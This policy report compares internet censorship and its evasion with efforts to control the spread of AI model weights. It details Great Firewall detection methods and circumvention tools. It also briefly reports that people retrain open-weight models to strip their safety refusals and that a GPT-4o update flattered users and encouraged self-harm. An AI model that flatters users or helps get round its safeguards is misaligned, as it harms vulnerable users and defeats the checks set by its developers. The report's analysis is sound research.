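# What Internet Censorship and Its Evasion Teach About Controlling the Spread of AI Model Weights

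## What is to be controlled, and why compare it with internet censorship?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model acquires in training. The developer runs large amounts of text, images or other data through a network of simple calculations and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the network's answers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) defines weights as the encoded form of what a model has learned. Weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training.

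Internet censorship is the blocking or removal of online information by a state, or by companies acting for one. States have practised it for about three decades, and people have tried to get round it for just as long. Engineers and political scientists have measured what the blocks catch, how hard they are to evade and who tries to evade them. Governments have far less experience of restricting AI models. The evidence on censorship is useful because in both cases the task is largely to stop easily copied information from reaching people who want it.

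The question matters now because developers are publishing the weights of models nearly as capable as the best private ones. A joint report by the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) cites an American developer's finding from September that a model whose weights the Chinese firm Zhipu had published could build complete cyberattack code by itself. It did so about as well as an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. By then, the Trump administration was reportedly weighing sanctions on Moonshot AI, the Chinese publisher of the Kimi K3 model. In October, the Chinese government proposed its own export limits. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that these could cover models with 2 trillion or more parameters (individual weights).

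### Files and services

People can use a model in two ways. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's servers, and users send it requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to call another. They receive its answers but never hold the weights. With an *open-weight model*, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Many models are both. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 through its own service before it published the weights, and Krywko (2026) pointed out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publication would let other organisations host and alter the model. Once the weights are public, no single provider can turn the model off.

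*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares a hosted model with an open-weight one, both released by OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written. Taking down the official copy would make the model much harder to find, but OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, object to sorting all AI into open and closed, but they agree that nobody can recall a model once its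 weights are released.

A developer can shut off a model it hosts, and a government can make it do so. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer in the world (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). This stopped foreign access, but American customers lost the models too. The government later lifted the restrictions.

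Publication also ends the developer's control over how people use the model. The provider of a hosted service can check who its customers are, filter their requests and close the accounts of those who break its rules. Someone with the weights can delete any filter that came with them. Refusals trained into the model itself take more work to remove, but Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained to drop such safeguards, and they conclude that the most a developer can do is make harmful retraining sufficiently burdensome. The House Homeland Security Committee says that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars of computing. Its chairmen add that a model is hard to trace after release because people download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that carry no mark of its origin. A government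 that tries to control one model may therefore have to control many altered versions of it.

China's draft export rules also distinguish between file and service. A commerce ministry spokesperson, quoted by Xie and Huang (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, said the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. The rules would cover a company that installs a restricted model on machines abroad, but not one that keeps the model in China and answers foreigners' requests through an API, an app or a website. They would also not cover technology that developers have already released to the public.

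### From developer to user

OpenAI trains gpt-oss-120b and at first holds the only copies of its weights. It uploads them to Hugging Face, a public repository where developers share models. A user somewhere in the world downloads the file, which crosses the networks of several carriers to reach the user's disk. The user then loads it onto suitable chips, owned or rented, and starts asking the model questions. A state can act at five places along this route.

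The earliest point of control is the *developer*. Before publication, only the developer holds the weights, and it has a known address and something to lose. A state can forbid the release, delay it or require a licence. After publication, the developer can withhold little except its next model.

The *repository or host* comes next. A repository stores the file for others to download, and a hosting company runs the model on its own servers for paying customers. A state can order either one to remove a model, or can make it liable for carrying one. Censors have long done the equivalent with websites. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025), a survey of current practice, mentions the seizure of web domains under court warrants during the 2017 independence referendum in Catalonia.

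The *network path*, meaning the companies that carry the traffic, comes next. Zhang and Sastry report that internet providers in India have blocked several thousand websites on orders from the central government or the courts, and that different providers use different methods. To block weights the same way, a carrier would have to know which traffic to stop.

The *user's device* is a fourth place. In 2015, South Korea required telecommunications companies to install a filtering app on every mobile phone they sold to people under 19. The AI counterpart would be a computer that will not open certain weights.

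The last thing to be controlled is the *computing hardware*. Large models run well only on powerful chips, and a state can restrict who buys or rents those chips. In November 2026 the US government issued rules on remote access to advanced American chips and servers (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

A hosted model takes a shorter route to the user. The developer is often also the host, the model runs on the provider's chips, and the user needs only a phone. Controls on the user's hardware therefore have little effect, but the provider can refuse any request.

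Scholars commonly sort censorship by whether it happens on the user's machine, in the network, or on the server. The developer and the repository would both count as servers in that scheme. It has no category for hardware, because reading a forbidden article takes no special machine.

### The language of blocking

This report uses several terms from censorship research. The *censor* is the state body, or the firm acting for it, that blocks traffic or content. For example, a broadband company acts as a censor when it blocks a pirate film site under a court order. *Circumvention* is reaching blocked content or services despite the censor, as when a business traveller gets a messaging app to work in a country that bans it. The traveller will probably use a *proxy*, a server that relays traffic to hide its true source or destination. It works like a neighbour who takes in a parcel for someone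 else, so that the shop sees only the neighbour's address.

*Collateral damage* is the lawful or valued traffic and activity that a block also stops. A school that blocks every page containing the word "breast" will also block some pages about cancer. How much collateral damage a censor will tolerate often determines how aggressively it can block. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown in June was an example of collateral damage in AI.

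A *chokepoint* is a place in the chain from maker to user where few actors can stop many transfers. Zhang and Sastry use the word for the places where control over information is most effective. They call a chokepoint hard if the censorship is open and permanent, as when a platform deletes an account, and soft if it is harder to notice, as when someone slows a connection. A slow connection is also an example of *friction*, which is the added money, time, skill or risk that a control imposes without making access impossible. A shop adds friction when it keeps cigarettes in a locked cabinet, so that adults can still buy them but have to ask.

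### How far the comparison holds

The two problems have much in common. Weights and banned articles are both information, so copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Seizing one copy does not affect the others. Both travel over networks that are now largely encrypted, where a carrier can see the addresses, timing and volume of traffic but usually cannot read its contents. In both cases the state depends on intermediaries, such as internet providers, platforms, app shops and hosting firms, to do most of the blocking.

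Internet censorship and the control of model weights both involve some people outside the government's jurisdiction. When the social network X declined to appoint a legal representative in Brazil, a court blocked the whole service, which cut off about 21 million users, according to Zhang and Sastry. More than 2.5 million people joined a rival, Bluesky, within days. A government that blocks one AI model should expect users to switch in a similar way, at least while other models of about the same quality are available.

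The differences matter more, and they do not all lead to the same conclusion. One difference is the direction of control. A censor mostly tries to keep content out of a population it governs, and it controls the networks around those people. Weight controls mostly aim to keep a file away from certain holders, many of whom live under another government and use networks the controlling state does not run, so much of what a censor can do at home is unavailable. The distinction is not absolute, since much of the House Homeland Security Committee's concern is about Chinese weights inside American companies, and keeping those out would look much more like ordinary censorship.

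Weights are also much larger than web pages, which favours the state. A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A model of 2 trillion parameters at 8 bits each therefore takes up two terabytes. Storing each weight in 4 bits (a form of compression called quantisation, which reduces quality somewhat) halves that to one terabyte. A news page is typically a few megabytes, several hundred thousand times smaller, and any phone can display it. Someone who wants to use a very large model has to move a very large file and then find an expensive machine to run it on.

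Sharing helps people evade controls on model weights. A banned article affects one reader at a time, so a censor who stops most readers stops most of the effect. But one competent person with a copy of a model can run it for a laboratory, a company or a criminal gang, or pass the file on by hand, so the other members never have to get past the block themselves. Counting the people a control blocks is a natural way to measure censorship, but it can make a weight control look far more successful than it is.

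### Two aims

Governments that talk about restricting AI models usually want one of two results, and often do not say which. The first is to reduce widespread use. A government may worry that thousands of companies will come to depend on foreign models, or that people with no particular skill will use a model with its safeguards removed to harass or defraud others. In either case, a control helps in proportion to the number of people it deters. Making models harder to get or use may therefore be enough, and it matters little if an engineer can get around the control in a weekend.

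The other aim is to deny the weights to a few determined people. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an openly available Chinese hacking tool powered by a model from the developer DeepSeek. A control that discourages nearly everyone else still fails at this aim if it doesn't stop someone like that.

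A control can prevent nearly all direct use of a file and still fail to stop the file from getting out. Suppose a control defeats 99 of every 100 attempts, and 500 people each try once, independently. On average five will succeed, so direct use falls by 99 per cent, which most censors would consider a great success. But the chance that all 500 fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. Somebody will almost certainly get the file, and if that person shares it, even the 99 per cent reduction may not last. The risk is lower with a hosted model, because a person who gets past the block receives only answers, and the provider can still close the account.

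Who the few are also matters. A lone fraudster, an organised gang and a foreign army differ greatly in money, skill and patience, so an obstacle that keeps a model from the fraudster may be trivial for the army.

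## How do states detect and block forbidden traffic?

Censors have had the most practice on the network path, one of the five places where a state can act. China filters the traffic that crosses its borders with the Great Firewall. Its operators do not explain how it works, so researchers rent machines on both sides of the border, send test traffic between them and infer the rules from what arrives. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the methods found so far. The firewall blocks site names, addresses and unencrypted pages, and it detects proxies by analysing traffic and by contacting suspected servers.

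### One connection, step by step

Suppose someone in Beijing types google.com into a browser. The browser needs the numerical address (IP address) of a Google server, so it sends a query to the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. The query usually travels unencrypted, so China's Great Firewall can read it. If the name is on the firewall's blocklist, the firewall sends back a forged answer with a wrong address, and the browser doesn't reach Google. Zohaib, Zao and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, tested for forged answers by sending queries from Beijing to an American address where no DNS server was running, so any answer had to come from the firewall.

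If the user already has the right address, or gets it through an encrypted directory service, the firewall can still discard every packet (a small unit of data) sent to that address. This takes few resources, but many websites can share one address, so the block may also affect lawful sites. Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues (2025) call this overblocking in *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement*.

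If the packets get through, the browser and the site set up an encrypted connection with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that protects most web pages. They start with an exchange of messages called a handshake. The browser's first message normally includes an unencrypted field, the server name indication (SNI), which names the site so that a server hosting many sites can select the right one. If that name is on the firewall's blocklist, the firewall forges a "reset" packet, which makes the two ends drop the connection, and briefly disrupts new attempts as well. The contents are encrypted after the handshake, so a carrier watching a download from Hugging Face would see the site's name but not which model the user was fetching.

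QUIC, a newer protocol, encrypts the opening message too. The web company Cloudflare estimated in 2024 that more than 30 per cent of web requests used it. By design, this first layer of encryption is weak. The browser derives the key from numbers it sends unencrypted in the same packet, so anyone watching can derive it too. The firewall began doing this on April 7, 2024. Zohaib and colleagues sent QUIC openings from seven machines in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou to servers abroad. They found that the firewall decrypts the opening packet, reads the site name and, if the name is on its blocklist, drops everything the user sends to that server and port for three minutes. (A port is a number that identifies the program a packet is for.) More than 90 per cent of the blocks took effect within a second.

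The firewall doesn't have enough computing power for all this decryption. In a week of tests in November 2024, it blocked the largest share of forbidden connections in the early morning, when there is little traffic, and the smallest during the day. Between 3 and 6 a.m. it blocked at least half. It missed more of them when the researchers sent it more QUIC packets to process. To save work, the firewall ignores any packet whose source port is not higher than its destination port. On an American university's network, this rule would have skipped about 70 per cent of the packets in question and still covered 92 per cent of QUIC connection openings.

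Because this filter matches names against a list, it mostly errs by letting forbidden traffic through. It is also dangerous because a single packet triggers the three-minute block, and an attacker can forge the sender's address on that packet. Zohaib and colleagues showed that one machine forging packets could cut off most of their own test servers from a machine in China. The same attack could cut off the whole country from every foreign DNS server, so the researchers reported it to China's computer emergency team.

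The filters also use different blocklists. The researchers tested about seven million popular domain names. In one week in January 2025, the DNS filter blocked about 107,000 of them and the TLS filter about 102,000, while the QUIC filter had blocked about 58,000 over the preceding three months. About 40,000 names were on all four lists, counting the one for unencrypted pages. A browser often tries several of these protocols in turn when it opens a page, so a user who gets past one filter may still be blocked by another.

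### Contacting the suspect

Someone who still wants to reach google.com can connect through a proxy abroad. The firewall can then detect only an encrypted stream to an address that isn't on its blocklist. To block the connection, the censor has to identify the server as a proxy from its traffic. That requires deep packet inspection, which examines the contents and patterns of traffic as well as its addresses.

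Patterns alone produce many false leads, so China added *active probing*, in which the firewall connects to a suspected server to test whether it responds like a proxy. In 2012 the target was Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides who is communicating with whom. Tor's software offered an unusual set of encryption methods in its TLS handshake, so the firewall flagged connections with that set and then probed the servers to confirm. Ensafi and colleagues analysed the probing of several protocols in 2015. The firewall at first sent probes every 15 minutes but later sent them in near real time.

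In 2020, Alice and colleagues studied how China's Great Firewall blocks Shadowsocks, a popular proxy protocol that encrypts every byte and so has no recognisable header. From May 2019, the firewall flagged suspected Shadowsocks connections by the length of the first packet and how random its bytes looked. It then probed the server in stages, typically about a minute after the user connected, and replayed some probes as many as 47 times. Developers responded by rewriting their servers so that their responses to unknown clients revealed nothing. Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023) report in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* that these servers stayed unblocked from September 2020 until November 2021.

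Research of this kind shows what a censor does, but it can't easily show how much the censor catches, because only the censor sees all the traffic. Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting*, avoided this problem by acting as the censor. They installed a detector at Merit, an American internet provider serving about a million people, to detect OpenVPN, the most common protocol among commercial VPNs. A filter checked the first 100 packets of each connection for OpenVPN's message codes and its regular pattern of small acknowledgements. A second system then probed the suspected server and its neighbours.

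For a week in August 2021, the researchers sent their own VPN traffic through the network. The detector found 1,718 of 2,000 plain OpenVPN connections (85.9 per cent) and 1,468 of 2,020 that VPN companies had disguised (72.7 per cent). Some of these companies advertised their service as undetectable.

The researchers used Merit's ordinary traffic to measure false positives, the lawful connections that a detector wrongly flags. About 10 million connections were long enough to judge. The filter flagged 75,850 of them, and probing cleared all but 3,638. The researchers found other evidence of OpenVPN for 3,245 of those, which left 393 unexplained, a false-positive rate of at most 0.0039 per cent. But 2,580 of the confirmed connections apparently came from one smart locker at a university, which used OpenVPN to contact its manufacturer. A censor who blocked those connections would have broken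 the locker, even though the detector had identified the protocol correctly.

### Blocking whatever looks random

Probing takes time, and a well-built server can defeat it. On November 6, 2021, Chinese users reported that the firewall was again blocking Shadowsocks and similar proxies. This time it blocked them without probing first. Wu and colleagues worked out the rule by sending crafted packets from machines in Beijing to servers in San Francisco. They found that the firewall checked for a short list of features common in ordinary traffic and blocked traffic that had none of them, rather than matching traffic against a description of a proxy.

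The system examined only the first packet of data that the user sent over TCP, the protocol underneath TLS and most older internet traffic. It let the connection continue if that packet met any one of these conditions:

- the average number of 1-bits per byte was 3.4 or less, or 4.6 or more;
- the first six bytes were all printable characters (basic letters, digits, punctuation and the space);
- more than half of all the bytes were printable;
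- more than 20 printable bytes came in a row;
- the opening bytes matched TLS or HTTP, the protocol for unencrypted web pages.

The bit count is a rough test of randomness. A byte has eight bits, and in well-encrypted data each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average is four 1-bits per byte. Ordinary traffic contains text and long runs of zeros, which pull the average away from four. The opening TLS message from a 2022 version of Chrome averaged 1.56.

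Encrypted packets rarely escape the filter by chance. In a random packet of *n* bytes, the average number of 1 bits per byte has a standard deviation of √(2/*n*). At 200 bytes that is 0.1, so the limits of 3.4 and 4.6 are each six standard deviations from the expected value of 4. A random packet is more likely to escape because its first six bytes are all printable. Since 95 of the 256 possible byte values are printable, the chance of this is (95/256)^6, or about 1 in 380.

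Wu and colleagues discovered that the firewall counts bits by repeating each of the 256 possible bytes 100 times and sending the resulting strings. The firewall blocked 40 of them, all made from bytes with exactly four 1s. Seventy bytes have four 1s, and the other 30 are printable characters. The researchers then alternated a byte that has seven 1s with a byte that has one. Strings of either byte alone had passed, but the firewall blocked the mixture, which averages four 1s per byte.

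After a match, the firewall dropped everything the user sent to that server and port for two or three minutes. Across 109,489 affected addresses, each connection carrying random data had only a 26.3 per cent chance of being blocked, independently of the others. The researchers suspect the firewall examined only about a quarter of connections, to save computing power and limit wrongful blocks.

The blocking also affected only a small share of destinations. Wu and colleagues scanned a tenth of the internet's older-style (IPv4) addresses for web servers and got clear results for 5.5 million, of which 98 per cent were unaffected. The rest belonged mainly to companies that rent out virtual servers, where an individual can set up a proxy in minutes. The affected networks included Alibaba's American network and parts of Amazon's, DigitalOcean's and Linode's. Cloudflare and Akamai, which mostly deliver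 other companies' websites, were largely unaffected.

To estimate how much legitimate traffic the rules would block, the researchers tested them on 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder between July and September 2022. The rules would have blocked about 0.6 per cent. Few people on an American campus need a proxy to escape censorship, so nearly all of these were probably false positives. Many also began with the same few bytes, which random data would not do. Five per cent began with the same six bytes, and the censor could have avoided blocking those by adding one more exemption.

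The 0.6 per cent figure depends on the researchers having inferred the rules correctly. To check this, they took the 442,928 distinct openings that the inferred rules would have blocked, attached random data, and sent them through the real firewall, which let only one pass.

The blocking ended on March 15, 2023. In later slides, Wu and colleagues compared its dates with the political calendar. It started two days before a meeting of the Communist Party's central committee and stopped two days after the end of the parliamentary session that re-elected Xi Jinping as president. The dates suggest that the authorities tolerated more collateral damage at politically sensitive times. But developers of circumvention tools had known how to evade the rule for more than a year, so it may no longer have been worth the trouble.

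### Why a small error rate is too large

Because forbidden traffic is rare, a detector that wrongly flags only 0.6 per cent of other traffic can still block more permitted connections than forbidden ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million connections go to proxies, and the detector catches 90 per cent of them. It blocks 900 proxy connections and 5,994 others (0.6 per cent of the remaining 999,000), so only 13 per cent of its blocks hit a proxy.

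In general, if a fraction *p* of connections go to proxies, and the detector catches a fraction *d* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, then the share of its blocks that are correct is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is very small, a good *d* can't make up for a mediocre *f*. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

A censor can raise *p*, and so make fewer wrongful blocks, by looking only where proxies are common. Suppose all 1,000 proxies in the example sit on rented servers, and that rented servers receive just 20,000 of the million connections. If the detector ignores everything else, it still blocks 900 proxies, but its wrongful blocks fall from 5,994 to 114, so almost nine in ten blocks are correct. This is presumably why the firewall concentrated on server-rental companies. However, a detector restricted in this way misses any proxy hosted elsewhere.

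Examining only a quarter of the connections cuts correct and wrongful blocks by the same proportion, so the share of blocks that are wrongful stays the same. But it affects proxy users more than others, because they open many connections to the same server. If each connection has a 26.3 per cent chance of being blocked, the chance that ten in a row get through is 0.737^10, or about 5 per cent. An ordinary program that opens one odd-looking connection gets through about three times in four.

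Another way to improve the odds is to run a quick test on everything and a more thorough one on whatever it flags. Wendzel and colleagues note that censors often work in two such stages because they lack the resources to study every packet closely. The OpenVPN detector did this, and at its measured rates the illustrative million would yield about 860 correct blocks and 39 wrongful ones. *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic* (2025) tested a much less accurate method, based on timing. At the network level, a proxied connection ends at the proxy, but the website's replies come from further away, and the mismatch in delay reveals the proxy. According to a summary in the online Circumvention Corpus, the method detects more than 70 per cent of visits at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. In the illustrative million, that means about 700 correct blocks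 and 10,000 wrongful ones.

### A handshake inside a handshake

Many proxies now hide inside real TLS connections, which the randomness rule always exempted. *Fingerprinting Obfuscated Proxy Traffic with Encapsulated TLS Handshakes* (Xue, Kallitsis and colleagues, 2024) examines a remaining sign of proxy use, a second TLS handshake inside the first connection. When someone visits a secure website through a proxy, their browser performs a handshake with the website inside the encrypted tunnel to the proxy. Ordinary connections to websites almost never contain this second handshake. An observer can't read it, but its messages come in a fixed order and have typical sizes, which encryption leaves roughly unchanged. The browser's first message is usually 200 to 550 bytes long, and the site's reply, which includes its certificate, can run to several thousand.

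The researchers returned to Merit for 30 days from March 16, 2023. They trained their detector on ordinary TLS handshakes, so it needed no samples of proxy traffic. It monitored connections passively and sent no probes. They then visited the 1,000 most popular websites through 23 kinds of proxy. The detector caught 85 per cent of Shadowsocks connections and between 73 and 78 per cent for the three other leading protocols. Over the same month it processed more than 110 million of the provider's own connections and wrongly flagged at most 0.0544 per cent of those that used TLS.

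That is about a tenth of the error rate of the randomness rule. In the illustrative million, it means roughly 750 correct blocks and 540 wrongful ones. If proxies are a tenth as common, wrongful blocks outnumber correct ones by about seven to one. Xue and colleagues expect that a national firewall using the method would flag more lawful connections than proxies. The detection rate matters less than it seems to, because one browsing session through a proxy can open hundreds of connections, and the censor has to recognise only one of them to block the server.

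The test overstates how well the detector works, for two reasons. First, the researchers made their browser use TLS 1.2, an older version with a longer and more distinctive handshake. When they let the browser choose, about 62 per cent of connections used TLS 1.3, and a detector trained on that version made far more mistakes. Second, most of the test proxies opened a separate connection for each request. When a proxy mixes several requests into one connection, the inner handshake is hidden among other packets, and the detection rate fell below 23 per cent in most cases.

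### Selling the firewall

Chinese censors follow this research. On September 11, 2025, someone leaked more than 500 gigabytes of source code, work logs and internal messages from two organisations behind the Great Firewall. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* identifies the organisations as Geedge Networks, a company whose chief scientist is the firewall's designer, Fang Binxing, and the MESA Lab at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The files include the lab's reading notes on the nested-handshake research. According to a digest by Lantern, which makes a circumvention tool, the notes list the method's weak points: it does badly when proxies mix requests, it has no published source code, and it had not been tested on QUIC. The notes are evidence that the lab was interested in the method, but not that the firewall uses it.

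The leak also showed that Geedge sells these techniques. Fang started the company to market the firewall's technology abroad, according to slides presented to the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, which cite Chinese media coverage of a speech. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* describes the main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway. Telecom operators install it in their networks, where it can scan, filter or block nearly all of a country's traffic. Add-on software lets security agencies look up who is using a VPN and use the results to issue new blocking rules. The gateway combines deep packet inspection, active probing and machine-learning classifiers, according to Lantern's summary of an analysis by the research group InterSecLab.

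A government that buys the gateway needs money and operators who will install the equipment, but it doesn't need researchers who can work out how to recognise Shadowsocks. Kazakhstan was among the first customers, and The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025) reports that Ethiopia and Myanmar followed. Geedge gave all three governments abilities they had not had before. Myanmar's junta has used the system to enforce a ban on VPNs.

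Pakistan kept its ability to filter traffic after Sandvine, the Canadian company that supplied its filtering system, left. Geedge, a Chinese company, built on the existing hardware and improved its ability to detect and block circumvention tools, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). Pakistan's telecom regulator acknowledged more than 100,000 instances of content blocking in 2024.

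Geedge also has customers inside China. Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* reports that the company has built provincial filters that are separate from the national firewall, so some users may have to get past two systems. The leaked files also suggest that outsiders have underestimated how much the censors block. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted 6.9 million domain names from the files and tested them from five locations. They found 298,955 censored domains missing from the lists researchers normally use.

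Russia's filtering boxes, called TSPU, sit inside the networks of individual internet providers, whereas the devices that Zohaib and colleagues traced in China sit in the backbone networks of two large carriers. Russia's state regulator controls the boxes centrally, so it can change the rules everywhere at once without relying on each provider to carry out an order.

Russia also used a much simpler method to block QUIC. In March 2022 a researcher known as ValdikSS found that the boxes were blocking every connection that used version 1 of QUIC, went to the standard port for secure websites and carried at least 1,001 bytes in a packet. This rule requires no decryption or list of names. When a QUIC connection fails, most browsers fall back to TLS, where the site's name is usually readable. Lawful websites lose QUIC as well, though most users would notice at most a slightly slower page.

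## How do users get round the blocks, and what does it cost each side?

A censor can block a connection only if it differs in some way from the traffic the censor wants to let through. Designers of circumvention tools try to remove that difference or make it not worth acting on. *SoK* (Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues, 2016), a survey of 55 tools, designs and evaluations, distinguishes tools that vary their traffic so that it matches nothing on a blocklist from tools that copy traffic the censor allows.

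### Looking like nothing, or like a Skype call

Shadowsocks makes its traffic look like random bytes so that it doesn't match anything on a blocklist. Its designer doesn't have to study another program's traffic to imitate it, but the method stops working once the censor blocks unfamiliar traffic, as China began doing in November 2021.

Copying permitted traffic should avoid this problem. SkypeMorph, a design for the Tor network, made a connection to a proxy look like a Skype video call. The user's program and the proxy logged in to Skype, exchanged keys by text message and started a call that nobody answered. They then closed Skype and sent Tor's traffic in packets sized like those of a video call.

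In *The Parrot is Dead*, Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov (2013) argue that imitations like this always fail in the details. A real Skype call keeps a second connection open to control the first, and SkypeMorph left it out. Adding a fake one wouldn't help much, because the connections in a real call affect each other. If a censor deliberately drops some packets, a real program adjusts in ways the censor can see. Real programs also have their own ways of responding to malformed messages, including their own bugs. StegoTorus, another design, posed as a web server, but its responses matched no known server software.

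A tool that imitates another program has to copy its behaviour in every detail, because a censor can identify the tool from one mistake. Houmansadr and colleagues showed that even someone running a Wi-Fi hotspot could recognise these tools from a single session. They recommend running the real program and hiding data in its traffic, for example in the encrypted video of a real Skype call. Many newer proxies similarly hide data in real TLS connections, so researchers now look for a second handshake inside the connection.

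However, few censors seem to have looked for such subtle mistakes. Tschantz and colleagues searched 747 Tor blog posts and 13,337 bug reports from December 2007 to March 2015 for accounts of governments blocking Tor. Most of the censors' tests were simple. Thailand blocked Tor's website, and Saudi Arabia cut off any web request containing "/tor/". In 2011 Iran recognised Tor by how long its security certificates were valid. Censors preferred to read traffic with little effort or to probe a suspected server, and they avoided tests that might give a wrong result if a packet was lost. They also often intervened earlier, while users were still looking for the program or a proxy's address. Academic designers, meanwhile, were mostly defending against complex analysis of connections already in use.

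These records are more than ten years old, and censors have improved since, though China's randomness filter too needed little computing power. Users have to find a copy of the program, and even a near-perfect disguise does little for those who can't.

### Hiding behind a company

Another approach, called *domain fronting*, is to send forbidden traffic through a large company's servers, so that blocking it would also cut off a company the censor wants to keep reachable. A secure web request usually names the site twice, once in the readable opening message and once inside the encryption. The user's program puts a permitted name in the opening message and the forbidden one inside. For example, the censor sees a connection to an Amazon server, which decrypts the request and forwards it to the messaging app Signal.

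To stop this, a censor has to block everything that uses the permitted name. Tschantz and colleagues cite a survey of 1,175 Chinese internet users by Robinson and colleagues. The most widely used tool in the survey was GoAgent, which relayed traffic through Google's cloud. Robinson and colleagues concluded that a tool's most important property is the collateral damage that blocking it would do, because a censor will spare a technology that the regime considers indispensable.

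In 2018 Google and Amazon stopped forwarding domain-fronted traffic, as they could have done at any time. No censor had found a way to detect the traffic. Batke and Edelson report in *Evading the Locknet* that some observers attribute the change to pressure from Russia. Similarly, a state may hesitate to block a whole commercial cloud to stop access to a model file, but the cloud company can still delete the file.

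### Changing addresses faster than the censor can list them

A proxy's operator also has to tell users its address without telling the censor. Tor at first published a list of all its relays, and in late 2009 China downloaded the list and blocked them. Tor had prepared for this in 2007 by creating *bridges*, relays that are not on the public list. Users could get a few bridge addresses from a website or by email, but so could the censors. Houmansadr and colleagues report that Chinese staff spent several weeks collecting by hand every bridge offered on Tor's website, and also collected those that Tor sent to Gmail users. By 2011 China could identify a new bridge in less than ten minutes by probing it. By 2016, according to Batke and Edelson, its censors were taking addresses from the source code of each new Tor release and blocking them before anyone in China could use them.

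Bridges that people shared privately lasted longer but served fewer users. Snowflake, a newer tool for reaching Tor, tries to serve many people by having too many addresses for censors to block. Volunteers run small proxies in their browsers or on their phones, often for short periods. A central server called a broker matches each user with a volunteer, and the two connect directly using WebRTC, a protocol for video calls in browsers. Users still have to reach the broker first, so Snowflake relies on hard-to-block channels such as domain fronting, where a company still allows it.

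Chen, Bocovich and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System*, tested whether a censor could list the volunteers' proxies. For 48 days in May and June 2025, they ran two programs that posed as users and recorded the proxy addresses the broker gave them, without connecting to any. The programs collected more than 21,000 addresses. The larger of Snowflake's two pools averaged about 159,700 proxies that June. After almost 400,000 replies from the broker, the researchers had found only 13,152 addresses in that pool, about 8 per cent of the average. Volunteers also came and went so often that blocks on many of the addresses would soon have been useless.

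The researchers sent few requests, to avoid disrupting a service that people rely on. A censor could send far more, because the broker set no limit. In simulations, larger attackers found and blocked many more proxies.

A censor could also block whole networks instead of single addresses. Chen and colleagues found that 1 per cent of the networks they observed held more than 30 per cent of the proxies. Blocking those networks would affect none of the 100 most popular websites and about 2.5 per cent of the top million. Many of these networks serve homes, so the block would also break direct calls to the people living there, which is damage the website figures leave out. More than half of the proxies would still work.

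### Russia's attempt to block Telegram

Russia's attempt to block Telegram from 2018 to 2020 tested how much collateral damage the government would accept. Telegram is a messaging app founded by the Russian brothers Pavel and Nikolai Durov. In July 2017 the FSB, Russia's security service, demanded the keys to decrypt users' messages. Telegram said its encryption made this impossible. A Moscow court ordered a ban on April 13, 2018, and the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, began enforcing it three days later.

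Telegram had prepared for the ban. It used Amazon and Google servers and moved to new addresses whenever Roskomnadzor blocked the old ones. Roskomnadzor then began blocking whole ranges of addresses. By April 18 it had blocked 18 Google and Amazon sub-networks containing more than 15 million addresses, according to Fortune's *How Telegram Is Trying to Dodge Russia’s Service Ban* (2018). The total was almost 18 million by April 26, when The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018) reported that hundreds of unrelated services were disrupted.

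Very few of these blocks hit Telegram. It was using only 18 of the three million Amazon addresses that Roskomnadzor had blocked, according to an analysis by the engineer Leonid Evdokimov cited in *The Telegram ban* (Ermoshina and Musiani, 2021). That study draws partly on 23 interviews with engineers, internet providers, journalists and activists. Meanwhile, Russians had trouble reaching YouTube and Google Translate. On April 26 and 27, the blocking also disrupted two Russian services, the search engine Yandex and the social network VKontakte. Fortune (2020) reported that it also knocked out the websites of universities and national media.

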